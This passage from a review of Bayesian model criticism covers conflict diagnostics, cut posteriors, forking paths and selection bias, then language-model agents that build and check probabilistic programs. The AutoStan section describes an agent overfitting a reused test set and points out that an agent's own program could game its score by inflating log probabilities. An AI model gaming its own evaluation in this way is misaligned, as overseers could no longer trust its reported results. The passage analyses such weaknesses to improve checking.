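Splitting every node requires fitting the model many times and will produce some false alarms by chance. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) adjusts for the number of comparisons. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) proposes a diagnostic that is easy to compute from existing draws and can also measure conflict between parts of the data.

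Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, object that node-splitting locates a conflict without describing it well. They add a parameter α to the model that represents a particular kind of departure, and compute

S = d/dα log p(y | α)

at the value of α that gives the original model. If S is unusually far from zero, the data favour that departure, which also suggests how to expand the model.

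### Keeping a doubtful part away from a sound one

Once an analyst distrusts a part of the model, she may want to stop it from distorting the others. Suppose the first part, or module, has parameters θ₁ and data Y₁. The second has parameters θ₂ and data Y₂, but also depends on θ₁. The ordinary posterior is

p(θ₁, θ₂ | Y₁, Y₂) = p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂) p(θ₁ | Y₁, Y₂)

The last factor lets the second module's data change the estimate of θ₁. A cut posterior removes that influence:

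p_cut(θ₁, θ₂) = p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂) p(θ₁ | Y₁)

With a cut, uncertainty about θ₁ still carries over to θ₂, but Y₂ no longer affects θ₁. A node-split blocks information in both directions.

In *Better together?*, Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) demonstrate the benefit on simulated data. The first module has 100 accurate measurements of a quantity θ₁ whose true value is 0. The second has 1,000 measurements with an unknown bias θ₂, whose true value is 1. The prior on the bias is far too optimistic, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.

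| | True value | Full posterior mean | Cut posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest, θ₁ | 0 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Bias, θ₂ | 1 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Sum, θ₁ + θ₂ | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The full posterior gets both parameters badly wrong but their sum almost exactly right, so a check on the average of the 1,000 biased measurements would pass. Jacob and colleagues also compared the total log scores of the predictions. On the accurate data, the first module alone scored higher than the full model, at −144.5 against −165.0. On the biased data, the full model scored higher, at −1,423 against −1,443 for the cut.

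They propose first choosing the distribution of θ₁ by how well it predicts Y₁, because the first module gives θ₁ its meaning. Only then should the analyst compare ways of estimating θ₂. Plummer's earlier work on cut posteriors includes an example that relates cervical cancer to the prevalence of human papillomavirus in 13 countries, and the procedure selected the cut posterior there too. In the full model, a doubtful regression for cancer altered the prevalence estimates, even though surveys had measured prevalence directly. The full and cut posteriors for the strength of the relationship barely overlapped, so they could lead to different decisions.

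Cutting has drawbacks. If the bias in the simulated example were about as small as the prior implied, the full posterior for θ₁ would have a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the cut posterior, so ignoring the second dataset would discard almost half of the information about θ₁. The cut posterior also predicts the second dataset less well, and it can be hard to compute. Cutting does not repair the doubtful module either. If the cancer regression has the wrong form, its coefficients and any safety claim that depends on them remain unreliable after the cut.

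### Testing every part from one fit

Node-splitting requires the analyst to choose which part to check and then refit the model. Covington and Miller, in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, test many parts with a single fit. They rewrite the model so that all its randomness comes from u-values, which are independent numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, one for each parameter and each observation. In the hospital model, a hospital's u-value is the share of the fitted distribution of hospitals below its true figure. The twentieth hospital's u-value is about 0.9998.

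Like simulation-based calibration, the method relies on the fact that a posterior draw behaves like a draw from the prior when the model generated the data. Here the data are real, so a failure indicates a problem with the model, provided the computation is sound. For each posterior draw, the method tests whether a chosen group of u-values is uniform, whether its members depend on one another, and whether they depend on an outside variable. It then combines the p-values from all the draws with the same Cauchy transformation that Tesso and Vehtari use for dependent points.

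One example uses 8,730 answers from 1,760 adolescents, who said up to six times whether they smoked regularly. The first model gave each person a separate tendency to smoke, drawn from a normal distribution. The u-values depended on the survey round and on whether the parents smoked, so Covington and Miller added both to the model. The observations then passed the check, but the u-values for the personal tendencies were not uniform, with a p-value of 0.0000003. This suggested that the normal distribution of tendencies was misspecified, so they replaced it with a mixture of two normal distributions. The p-value rose to 0.78, and nearly everyone in one of the two groups had never smoked regularly during the study.

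One part of a model can fail its test because another part is wrong. Covington and Miller analysed 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882. When they deliberately used a bad prior, the test of the measurement noise failed even on simulated data for which the noise model was correct. They found that the strongest departures usually, but not always, occur in the faulty part.

Each part of a model can look right on its own even when the model misses dependence between the parts, so dependence has to be tested too. Covington and Miller simulated 100 yes-or-no outcomes, each of which copied the previous one with probability 0.8 and was otherwise random. Their model treated the outcomes as independent. The test for uniformity missed this error (p = 0.74), but the test for dependence between neighbours detected it (p = 0.000005).

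### When sound parts make a faulty whole

Suppose a plant has a main cooling pump and a backup, and each fails on 1 start in 1,000. If the model treats them as independent, it gives a probability of one in a million that both fail. Now suppose that a power fault, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each start, stops both pumps. If s is the probability of this shared cause and a is each pump's probability of failing for other reasons, then

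Pr(both fail) = s + (1 − s)a²

This is at least 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the model's figure, however reliable the pumps are otherwise. The separate failure rates barely change. If the power fault comes on top of the other failures, each rate rises from 0.001 to 0.0011, and the analyst would need about 800,000 starts of one pump to detect the difference reliably. If the original rate already includes power faults, the separate rates do not change at all:

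| | Independent pumps | Pumps with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given pump fails | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability that the backup fails when the main pump does | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Probability that both fail | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

Testing the model of each pump separately cannot distinguish the two columns, because each model is correct and the only error is in the assumption that connects them.

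Starting the pumps together can reveal the problem. With the shared cause, 30,000 joint starts have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one double failure, compared with 3 per cent if the pumps are independent. But 30,000 joint starts without a double failure would only suggest that the probability of a double failure is below 1 in 10,000 per joint start. Direct support for the figure of one in a million would require about 3 million joint starts with no double failure.

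Existing records may help if they show what the backup did whenever the main pump failed. If the pumps share a cause of failure, 29 failures of the main pump would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one in which the backup failed too. Engineers who suspect a particular cause can also trigger it deliberately. Cutting the power once would show that both pumps stop, but the engineers would still need to estimate how often the power fails. Such a test also cannot find a cause that nobody has thought of.

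A model with 20 components has 190 pairs, so analysts have to choose which to test jointly. They should start with pairs whose failure probabilities the safety argument multiplies together, especially if the two components share a power supply, a sensor, a maintenance crew, software or exposure to the weather. They should then test pairs in which one component's output is the other's input. For example, an analyst may have checked a model of the operators only on accurate temperature readings, although the sensor model sometimes produces false ones. She should run the two models together and compare the results with records of the real sensors and operators taken at the same moments. Those records have to include extreme conditions, because components that fail almost independently on ordinary days can still fail together in a heatwave.

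## Does revising the model after each check spoil the guarantees?

When a check fails, the analyst revises the model and checks it again. The theory behind posterior intervals and p-values assumes that she chose the model before seeing the data. After a few rounds of revision, the model depends on the data, and neither the intervals nor the p-values account for that.

A 95 per cent posterior interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value if the parameter came from the model's prior and the data came from its likelihood. An analyst who revises her model did not hold these assumptions about the final version at the start. She used the data to choose it from a wider range of possibilities, and its posterior leaves out the rest of that range. A p-value compares the real data with replicated datasets, on the assumption that she would have used the same model and test statistic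 for all of them.

On the fault log, the stated risk of error can be far below the real one. Suppose the analyst starts with the Poisson model, checks the ratio of the variance to the mean at the 5 per cent level, and switches to a negative binomial model only if the check fails. The site with a variance of 2.2 breaks the safety specification, but about 60 per cent of its year-long logs pass the check. For those logs she keeps the Poisson model, whose posterior typically puts about 99 per cent of its weight on rates that meet the specification. She therefore declares this unsafe site safe about 60 per cent of the time, typically reporting a risk of error of about 1 per cent.

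### Forking paths

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why honest and careful researchers run into this problem. Someone who runs dozens of tests and reports the best one is fishing. But a researcher's p-value is also misleading if she runs only one test, chosen because it seemed the most sensible after she looked at the data. With different data she would have chosen a different test, and a p-value depends on what she would have done with data she never saw.

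One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study that reported that women near peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers combined the two colours, but a difference in only one of them would also have fitted their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. The researchers replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical tests.

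Every check in the Bayesian workflow creates a fork of this kind. If the first model fails a check, the analyst moves to a second, but with different data she would have kept the first. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2020 paper, describing such revisions as a form of "fitting to data" that neither the prior nor the likelihood accounts for.

Their example is their own forecast of the 2020 US presidential election for *The Economist*. At one point the model gave Joe Biden a 99 per cent chance of winning the national vote. That seemed too high, so they rechecked the model, found bugs, and increased the correlation between states. The probability fell to 98 per cent. They might never have found the errors if the original forecast had seemed more plausible. They conclude that this "implies a problem with a fully Bayesian interpretation" of the final probabilities. Yao and Gelman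 (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, go further and say that checking models is necessary but "destroys the coherence of Bayesian inference". They would still use Bayesian logic to expose bad assumptions.

### Choosing the best of many models

One part of the problem is easy to quantify, even though nobody can list every fork. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) studies what happens when an analyst picks the model with the highest cross-validation score. It defines selection-induced bias as the chosen model's estimated elpd minus its true elpd. Each model's estimate may be almost unbiased, but part of the chosen model's lead is probably due to luck.

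If 20 equally good models have independent errors with standard error s, the best will look about 1.87 s better than it is. McLatchie and Vehtari use a slightly cautious approximation for K models:

S = Φ⁻¹((K − ½) / K)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution.

| Equally good models | Expected bias | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 s | 0.67 s |
| 20 | 1.87 s | 1.96 s |
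| 100 | 2.51 s | 2.58 s |
| 1,000 | 3.24 s | 3.29 s |

If s is 5 nats, the best of 20 models would look 9 nats better than it is. The rule of thumb that differences above 4 nats are meaningful suits a comparison of two models and doesn't protect against this bias. Similar models usually have correlated errors, which reduces the bias. At a correlation of 0.9, the bias for 20 models would be 0.59 s.

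To apply the correction, the analyst measures each model's elpd against a simple baseline, estimates the spread of these differences from their upper half, and multiplies that spread by S. The result is the lead that the best model would show by chance alone. If its actual lead is smaller, McLatchie and Vehtari advise against selecting one model and suggest averaging the models' predictions.

The bias builds up when an analyst adds inputs one at a time, keeping whichever improves the score most. When luck could explain a step's gain, McLatchie and Vehtari subtract 1.5 times the threshold from it. The factor is above 1 because an input that looks good by luck usually makes predictions worse. Suppose the analyst tries 20 useless inputs, unrelated to one another, one at a time at a site that really is Poisson. In large samples, an input whose coefficient is z standard errors from zero appears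 to change elpd by z²/2 − 1, but really changes it by −z²/2. The largest |z| is typically about 2.1, so the best-looking input appears to raise elpd by 1.2 nats but actually lowers it by 2.2. With flat priors, the 95 per cent interval for its coefficient excludes the true value, zero, in 64 per cent of logs.

In simulations with 100 candidate inputs, 15 of which mattered, the correction came close to finding the point where further inputs stopped helping. It underestimated the bias when there were only as many observations as inputs. The factor of 1.5 is also a rough guess, based on a correlation from a single published example. The correction's main advantage is speed, since it needs no new fits, while nested cross-validation repeats the whole search for every fold. But it corrects only for choices made by score, not for revisions made after looking at a graph.

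### Is it enough to expand the model?

Gelman and colleagues reply that their workflow does not search for the best-fitting model. When there are many candidate models, Gelman and colleagues would embed them in a larger model, average their predictions, or use them all. Gelman and Shalizi also favour expanding the model.

This is a good answer when the larger model includes all the alternatives from the start and has a reasonable prior. Suppose the true coefficients of the 20 inputs vary around zero, with a standard deviation half the standard error of each estimate. The largest estimate is then typically 2.4 standard errors from zero. A model that includes all 20 inputs, with a prior of the right width, shrinks it to 0.47 standard errors, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.45. Intervals from this model have the right coverage even for an input the analyst picked because its estimate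 looked large.

Keeping the old model inside the new one also helps with the fault log. Suppose the analyst fits the negative binomial model to every log, whether or not the Poisson model passes, with a flat prior on how far the variance-to-mean ratio exceeds 1. By a rough calculation, even a log with a ratio of exactly 1 gives a probability of about 0.00011 for 10 or more faults, because a year of data cannot rule out a ratio of 1.1. She would declare the site with a variance of 2.2 safe in about 7 per cent of logs, down from 60 per cent, but she would also declare a true Poisson site safe in only about 37 per cent of logs.

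Priors that favour the simpler model can reduce overfitting. McLatchie and Vehtari found that priors that give most inputs little effect led to smaller and more stable models. For a safety claim, however, the simpler model may be less conservative. If the analyst gives the excess ratio a half-normal prior with scale 0.02, a log with a ratio of 1.1 yields a probability of 0.00006, and the unsafe site passes again.

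Expanding the model also does not remove the fork when the analyst uses the data to choose the expansion. The analyst adds extra variance because the ratio looked wrong, and might have added a weekly pattern if a different graph had looked wrong. In the election example, Gelman and colleagues did not want to average the final model with its buggy predecessor, and they could not average it with a better model that did not exist yet.

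Reporting every model shows readers how much the conclusions vary. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) argues that analysing data in many ways is good and that the mistake is to choose just one. But a complete list of the models an analyst fitted leaves out those she would have fitted to different data. *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) makes this point about an American Statistical Association statement that asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they ran.

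Gelman and colleagues also argue that a revised model that has survived severe tests is often more trustworthy than a preregistered model that nobody has tested. That is reasonable, and the revised fault model is clearly better than the untested Poisson. But we can't infer from this how often the whole process would approve a dangerous model. A check also stops being severe once the analyst has repaired the model to pass it.

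### Fitting all the reasonable models

A multiverse analysis fits a model for every combination of a set of reasonable modelling choices. In *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis*, Riha, Siccha and colleagues (2024) add a filtering step that removes models whose elpd is clearly below the best or that fail posterior predictive checks. They then repair any computational problems in the remaining models, and can extend the set and filter it again.

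Riha and colleagues applied this to 236 counts of seizures from a trial of an epilepsy drug. The first 24 models disagreed even about the direction of the drug's effect. Filtering left seven models, none of them Poisson, and these agreed much more closely. The team then extended the seven to 175 models. At first, filtering would have kept only models whose Pareto k values were too high for their elpd estimates to be reliable. After the team repaired the estimates and examined a few extreme patients, 29 models remained.

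The filter uses the same data as the fits, so the surviving models agree partly because of how they were selected. Riha and colleagues call any filtered set preliminary. But the method can reveal differences between models that an analyst would miss by choosing only one. In the fault log, the gamma and lognormal versions of the model would both survive, and the analyst would see that they give different values for the limit on days with 20 or more faults.

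### Preregistration and unseen data

Preregistration removes the forks by fixing the analysis in advance. Gelman and Loken say they could hardly have preregistered most of their own work, because they could not have formulated their most important hypotheses before seeing the data. In the 2024 piece on forking paths, a registered plan is a minimum to which researchers can add other analyses. An analyst can also register a rule for revising the model and simulate how often following it would lead her to approve an unsafe site, as in the 60 per cent calculation, but the resulting rate holds only for the kinds of site she thinks to simulate.

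She can instead explore freely and then test the final model once on new data. Gelman and Loken describe a group led by Brian Nosek that found a large, statistically significant link between perceptual judgement and political attitudes. Before publishing, the group repeated the experiment with a fixed plan and a large new sample. The group estimated that the repeat had more than a 99 per cent chance of success, but it gave a p-value of 0.59. New data are much harder to get for wars or financial crises, and the fault site would need another year of logging.

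A sealed test set is available immediately but leaves less data for everything else. If the analyst seals off a fifth of the fault log, a ratio check on those 73 days would flag the site with a variance of 2.2 about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the full year. Confirming the safety limit directly, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30,000 unseen days, none with 10 or more faults. If the model fails and she revises it in response, the test set is no longer unseen. An AI agent that keeps revising against the same test set, as AutoStan can, quickly makes it unreliable as an independent check.

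### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout* (2015), found a way to consult a test set repeatedly. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout data:

1. The analyst explores the training data freely and asks about the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm compares the average in the training data with the average in the holdout data.
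3. If the gap is below a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns the training average, so she learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any individual's data. Changing any one holdout record barely changes the probability of each answer, so the analyst learns too little about individual records to overfit to them.

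To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases with random labels and 10,000 attributes unrelated to those labels. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label agreed between the two sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier's true accuracy was 50 per cent, but reusing an ordinary holdout estimated it at above 63 per cent. Thresholdout, with a tolerance of about 4 percentage points, prevented this overfitting.

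The number of questions a reusable holdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that expose overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* reports that under naive reuse, the number grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset.

These growth rates leave out very large constants. The formula in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Dwork and colleagues, requires about 55 million holdout records for 100 questions, up to 10 cases of overfitting, an error of at most 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of failure. With fresh data for each question, a standard bound requires only about 1,700 records per question, or 170,000 in total. The experiment suggests that the method works with much less data than the formula requires, but a safety case that relied on the proof would need the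 full number. An error of 0.05 is also 500 times the limit in the fault specification.

### Which guarantees survive

Revision does not affect claims that are only about the final model. A proof that the Poisson model meets the specification remains valid however the analyst arrived at that model, and simulation-based calibration can still check whether the final program computes its posterior correctly. Strong evidence against an earlier model also remains strong. The fault log's variance-to-mean ratio was more than 13 standard deviations from the Poisson prediction, which would be overwhelming evidence even if she had tried a million statistics.

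Revising the model after each check can invalidate a modeler's claims about how often the final model will be right. Its intervals keep their stated coverage only if her prior included the alternatives before she looked at the data. Its estimated elpd is probably too high if she chose the model by that score, and a passed check no longer has a known error rate if she revised the model until it passed. To restore these guarantees, she needs either a revision rule fixed in advance, whose error rates she can simulate under stated assumptions, or data that had no influence on the model.

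## Can language models build and criticise the models?

Since 2024, several research groups have used language models to automate the cycle of building, checking and revising probabilistic models. A language model writes a probabilistic program, a sampler fits it, and a critic looks for misfit. The critic can be a fixed set of checks, another call to a language model, or both. Its findings go into the prompt for the next program, and the loop repeats until the checks pass or the budget runs out. On the fault log, such a system might start with a Poisson model, find that the counts vary more than that model predicts, and then write a negative binomial model.

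### The first automated loops

*Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) introduced an early version called BoxLM, named after George Box, who described science as repeated estimation and criticism. OpenAI's GPT-4V was both builder and critic. As the builder, it was given the data, a description of them and the best programs so far, and proposed new programs. PyMC, a Python library similar to Stan, fitted them. As the critic, it was given each program's score and the mean and variance the program predicted for each observation, and wrote advice for the next round.

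Li and colleagues tested BoxLM on four datasets from PosteriorDB, a public collection of data and expert-written models. They added a simulated version of each dataset, and another with all descriptive names removed. BoxLM matched the expert's model on 9 of the 12. Two of its three failures involved counts of peregrine falcons in France, which fell before they rose. When told that the data described a population, BoxLM chose logistic growth, a textbook model that cannot produce the initial fall. Without the names, it fitted a flexible curve to the simulated counts and nearly matched the expert. The third failure occurred without names, when BoxLM did not treat simulated death rates as coming from separate hospitals and chose a much worse model.

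BoxLM's critic always received the same summary statistics. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) instead used GPT-4 Turbo to write test statistics suited to each probabilistic model. GPT-4 Turbo was given the model's code and a description of the dataset, and wrote each statistic as a short Python function. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, then tested for misfit by computing posterior predictive p-values and applying a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of statistics tried.

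Li and colleagues tested this on simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The radon level depended on the floor of the house and the uranium in the ground, but the model under review left out the floor. The dataset also had two irrelevant columns, for county and soil. CriticAL wrote 20 critiques, of which five were significant at the 1 per cent level. Four of the five correctly identified the floor as the missing variable. The fifth identified an error in the model's range of radon values but not its cause. A language model that criticised the predictions without any tests gave generic advice, and revisions based on it often added every available column.

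A second experiment tested CriticAL with 24 statistics on correct models and deliberately wrong ones, such as a Poisson model of negative binomial counts. The false alarm rate closely followed the chosen threshold. At any given false alarm rate, CriticAL found more real faults than a standard check of the mean and variance. The experiment covered only six pairings of simple models and data, with 20 simulated datasets for each.

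Controlling false alarms in this way makes each test less sensitive. With 24 statistics and an overall level of 5 per cent, a single p-value has to be below about 0.002. At the fault site with a variance of 2.2, the variance-to-mean ratio would meet that threshold in only about 7 per cent of year-long logs, compared with 40 per cent if it were the only statistic tested. An automated critic that tries hundreds of statistics can therefore miss a small but dangerous misfit that one well-chosen check would have a fair chance of finding.

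### AutoStan and the test set

By 2026, a general-purpose coding agent could run the whole loop. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a dataset, a short description and 56 lines of general instructions. The agent wrote a Stan program, ran it, and received the negative log predictive density and the sampler's diagnostics, such as R-hat and divergences. The negative log predictive density is the average log score on hidden test observations with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The agent kept or reverted each change, and stopped after three failures in a row or 20 programs.

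Dürr used five datasets, one of them in two sizes. All but the football results were simulated, so the true model's score was known.

| Dataset | First program | Best program | True model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with outliers, 68 observations | 2.248 | 1.124 | 0.944 |
| Curve with outliers, 500 observations | 2.159 | 1.226 | 1.144 |
| 20 groups, 8 observations each | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.494 |
| 20 groups, 40 observations each | 1.404 | 1.401 | 1.404 |
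| 15 groups, each with its own line | 1.818 | 1.274 | 1.263 |
| German football results | 1.566 | 1.543 | Unknown |

The larger curve dataset shows how the two signals worked together. About 6 per cent of the training points were extreme outliers, and the agent's first model, a straight line with normal noise, fitted badly. A curve with heavier-tailed noise improved the score from 2.159 to 1.318 in one step. Later the agent described the outliers with a separate component. When it tried to estimate how widely they were spread, R-hat rose to 1.52 and the score got worse, so it went back to a fixed spread of 10 that it had chosen by looking at the data. The final model scored slightly better than TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions without stating a model. (The true model's scores on the curve datasets are out of reach, because they assume knowledge that the test points include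 no outliers.)

On the larger dataset with 20 groups, the agent's best program beat the true model, scoring 1.401 against 1.404. No forecast can beat the true model on average, but a wrong model can do so by luck on a particular test set. Over the 200 test observations, the lead was only about 0.5 nats in total. A model that is 0.5 nats worse than the truth in expectation will still beat it on about 31 per cent of test sets. The agent tried seven changes to its first program and kept every one that improved the score, even by 0.0001, so its selection favoured programs that were lucky in this way.

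With the 15 lines, the agent went further and modelled structure that was not there. The true relationship in each group was a straight line, and the agent had a model of that form by its second revision, with a score of 1.307. By the tenth revision it had bent every line at zero and reached 1.274. The gain over 75 test observations is 2.5 nats, below Stan's threshold of 4 nats for a meaningful difference. Dürr attributes both results to mild overfitting of the test set. The agent never read the test data, but it could learn a little about them from each score.

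A stricter rule for accepting changes would have helped. If the agent had kept only changes that gained at least 4 nats over the current model, it would still have given each group its own line, which gained 38 nats, but it would have rejected the bends. Dürr suggests cross-validation or changing the test set from time to time. Changing the test set removes the problem more directly, because an agent that checks a cross-validation score often enough can overfit that score too.

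Another weakness of AutoStan is that the agent's own Stan program receives the test answers and calculates the log probabilities used to score it. Dürr argues that the agent cannot game this score with over- or underconfident predictions, which is true if the program calculates the log probabilities correctly. But a program that set every log probability to 100 would beat any model that was scored correctly. Dürr reports nothing like this, and a person reading the code would notice it, but in a system that runs unattended, separate software should calculate the score.

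### How many faulty programs do the checks catch?

Programmers usually test generated code with unit tests, which confirm that it runs and returns output of the right kind, but a misspecified model can pass all of them. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how many faults different checks detect in 200 faulty programs, all of which run. The programs contain 14 kinds of fault, including using a Poisson model for overdispersed counts, assuming normal noise for data with outliers, and leaving out an input.

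| Checks | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| All three kinds of Bayesian check above | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus the score of a standard regression | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus the best score from a small library of models | 78% | 2% |
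| Posterior predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and the score of the correct program | 88% | 2% |

An analyst with a real problem doesn't have the correct program, so 62 to 78 per cent is the realistic range. Simulation-based calibration did no better than its own false-alarm rate, as expected, because it never compares the model with real data. The 2 per cent false-alarm rate is also optimistic, because Xu and colleagues excluded some kinds of model, such as mixtures, where the sampler failed even on the correct programs.

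The checks often missed two kinds of fault. They caught only 26 per cent of programs that used a straight line where the model needed a curved link between the inputs and the outcome, because these programs still matched the mean, spread and other features that the checks examined. They caught 56 per cent of programs that assumed constant noise when the noise level drifted over time. They caught 80 per cent of programs that ignored differences between groups, and missed some because the model's predictions were wide enough to cover the differences.

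The thresholds in such a system also affect what it can detect. Xu and colleagues accept a model whose held-out score is up to 0.15 nats per observation worse than the reference. At the negative binomial fault site, the Poisson model falls short by 0.135 nats, so it would usually pass on the score alone, but the check on the standard deviation would catch it. At the unsafe site with a variance of 2.2, the shortfall is far smaller, and the posterior predictive checks would flag the model in only about a tenth of year-long logs.

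Language models often misspecify probabilistic programs that they write from scratch. Xu and colleagues gave nine language models plain descriptions of simulated datasets, without hints about the right distribution. Most of the programs ran, but between 15 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) of those that ran were misspecified. The rate for GPT-5.1 was 34 per cent. The usual faults were a wrong likelihood, too little variance and a form of the model that the sampler could not explore.

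The researchers then gave the language models different kinds of feedback and asked them to repair their own programs. The results below cover 98 misspecified programs from the seven more capable models.

| Feedback to the language model | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Results of the Bayesian checks | 84% |
| Review by another language model | 71% |
| A general checklist for Bayesian modelling | 63% |
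| Only a request for a corrected version | 46% |
| Summary statistics and a report that all unit tests passed | 46% |
| A report that all unit tests passed | 36% |

Telling the language model that the unit tests had passed led to worse results than telling it nothing, apparently because it then left a wrong program unchanged. Measurements of misfit also helped more than another model's opinion of the code. In a separate experiment on planted faults, the benefit of feedback varied with the ability of the model writing the program. GPT-5.1 repaired 4 of 12 programs without feedback and 11 of 12 with the check results. GPT-5.5 repaired 10 of 12 either way, and the weakest models seldom improved the program even with a correct diagnosis. These repair rates may be higher than ordinary use would produce, because the rule for ending the loop includes a comparison with the correct program's score,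 which would not normally be available.

### Critics that explore the data

CriticAL's language model had no access to the data, and BoxLM had to fit the whole dataset into its prompt. *AgentBayes*, by Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, avoids both limits by dividing the work between two agents. The Interactor runs its own code on the raw data and the posterior draws, makes plots and writes a short report. The Modeler turns the report into several Stan programs, which the system fits and returns to the Interactor for criticism. At the end, the system selects the program with the highest elpd.

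| Dataset | Expert's elpd | AgentBayes's elpd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test coaching in eight schools | −30.7 | −30.5 | +0.2 |
| Growth of dugongs | 22.5 | 24.9 | +2.4 |
| Deaths after heart surgery on children | −40.3 | −38.5 | +1.8 |
| Peregrine falcons | −142.2 | −148.2 | −6.0 |
| Radon in 12,573 homes | −17,020 | −16,286 | +734 |

Farhang and colleagues count four of the five as matching or improving on the expert. The first three differences are too small to mean much, especially since the system picked the best of many programs. The radon difference is large enough to matter, and it came from two oddities in the data that the Interactor had found.

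The first oddity was in the column recording the floor where each measurement was taken. Its values normally ran from 0 for a basement to 3, but about 2 per cent of the rows contained a 9. The expert's model treated the column as an ordinary number, so it placed these measurements nine floors up. The Interactor flagged 9 as probably a special code, and AgentBayes gave each floor value its own effect.

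The second concerned uranium, which should have had one value per county but varied within 73 of the 386 counties. AgentBayes detected the variation and gave it a separate coefficient, which kept it from distorting the estimated effect of uranium. It did not find the cause, which the researchers later discovered: someone preparing the dataset had merged counties with the same name in different states, affecting 28 per cent of the observations. A person who knew this would have separated the counties instead of adding a coefficient.

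When Farhang and colleagues removed the Interactor, the system found neither problem and its elpd fell by 286. The radon case is the best evidence that an automated critic can find errors that experts overlooked in a widely used dataset. It also shows that the critic needs direct access to the raw data, because summary statistics such as the average floor would have hidden the code.

### Choosing the next experiment

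The systems above revise models of data that somebody has already collected. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, adds the choice of new experiments. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It fits a set of candidate models and weights them by how well they explain the data.
2. It chooses the experiment on whose outcome the candidates disagree most.
3. It runs the experiment and compares the result with its forecast.
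4. If the error is too large, it asks a language model for new candidates, fits them and drops the weakest.

The language model, GPT-5.6 Luna in the main tests, only proposes the form of new models. Numerical software fits and weights them, makes the forecasts and chooses the experiments.

Murphy tested the agent on three sets of simulated systems. In ChemBench, it had up to 25 experiments to learn how quickly an enzyme reaction runs under different conditions. It needed fewer experiments to reach a given accuracy than a method that combines a language model with automated equation search. However, this comparison covers only the 115 of 171 runs in which the other method could be scored at every stage. In GlucoseBench, the agent learned from six experiments on each of 30 virtual diabetes patients and predicted their response to new meals and insulin doses better than the alternatives. In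 NeuronBench, which simulates neurons with random internal noise, candidate models that included the noise predicted much better than deterministic ones, with an error of 0.38 against 7.41 in one example.

The agent sometimes predicted well without finding the true mechanism. For one reaction, its law predicted well after 15 experiments but included three factors that are not in the true law. Murphy cautions that a finite set of held-out tests does not establish which causes are at work.

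Experiments can still separate explanations that passive data cannot. Daily totals cannot show whether the site's fault rate varies or its faults trigger one another. Isolating the machines from one another would leave the average at 2 faults a day if the rate varies, but lower it to about 1.4 if faults trigger others. An agent that looks for experiments where its candidate models predict different results would choose this one over another year of logging, but only if the language model had proposed both explanations.

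New experiments also make it harder to overfit the check, because the agent forecasts each result before fitting any model to it. But the agent checks newly proposed models on data it has already fitted them to, so they aren't tested on new data until the next experiment.

### When the builder and the critic share a blind spot

A critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the builder. Suppose a language model leaves a weekly pattern out of 20 per cent of the models it builds, and a critic overlooks such omissions 20 per cent of the time. If the two errors are independent, 4 per cent of the models pass with the fault. If the critic is the same language model and overlooks 90 per cent of the omissions, 18 per cent pass.

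Nobody has measured this overlap for model criticism in the systems described here, but there are reasons to expect it. Zou and Liu found that errors in priors were almost perfectly correlated across language models from two companies. In BoxLM's peregrine case, the same language model proposed logistic growth and criticised the results, but it did not correct the mistake over several rounds. *Position*, a paper on scientific discovery from the machine learning conference ICML, warns that many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same data and that language models tend to settle on one explanation.

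Generating more models helps only if they don't all share the same faulty assumption. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) uses a language model to write many programs from an informal description of a problem, fits each one, and takes a weighted average of their results. This avoids relying on a single program. But if every program treats the days as independent, the average will too.

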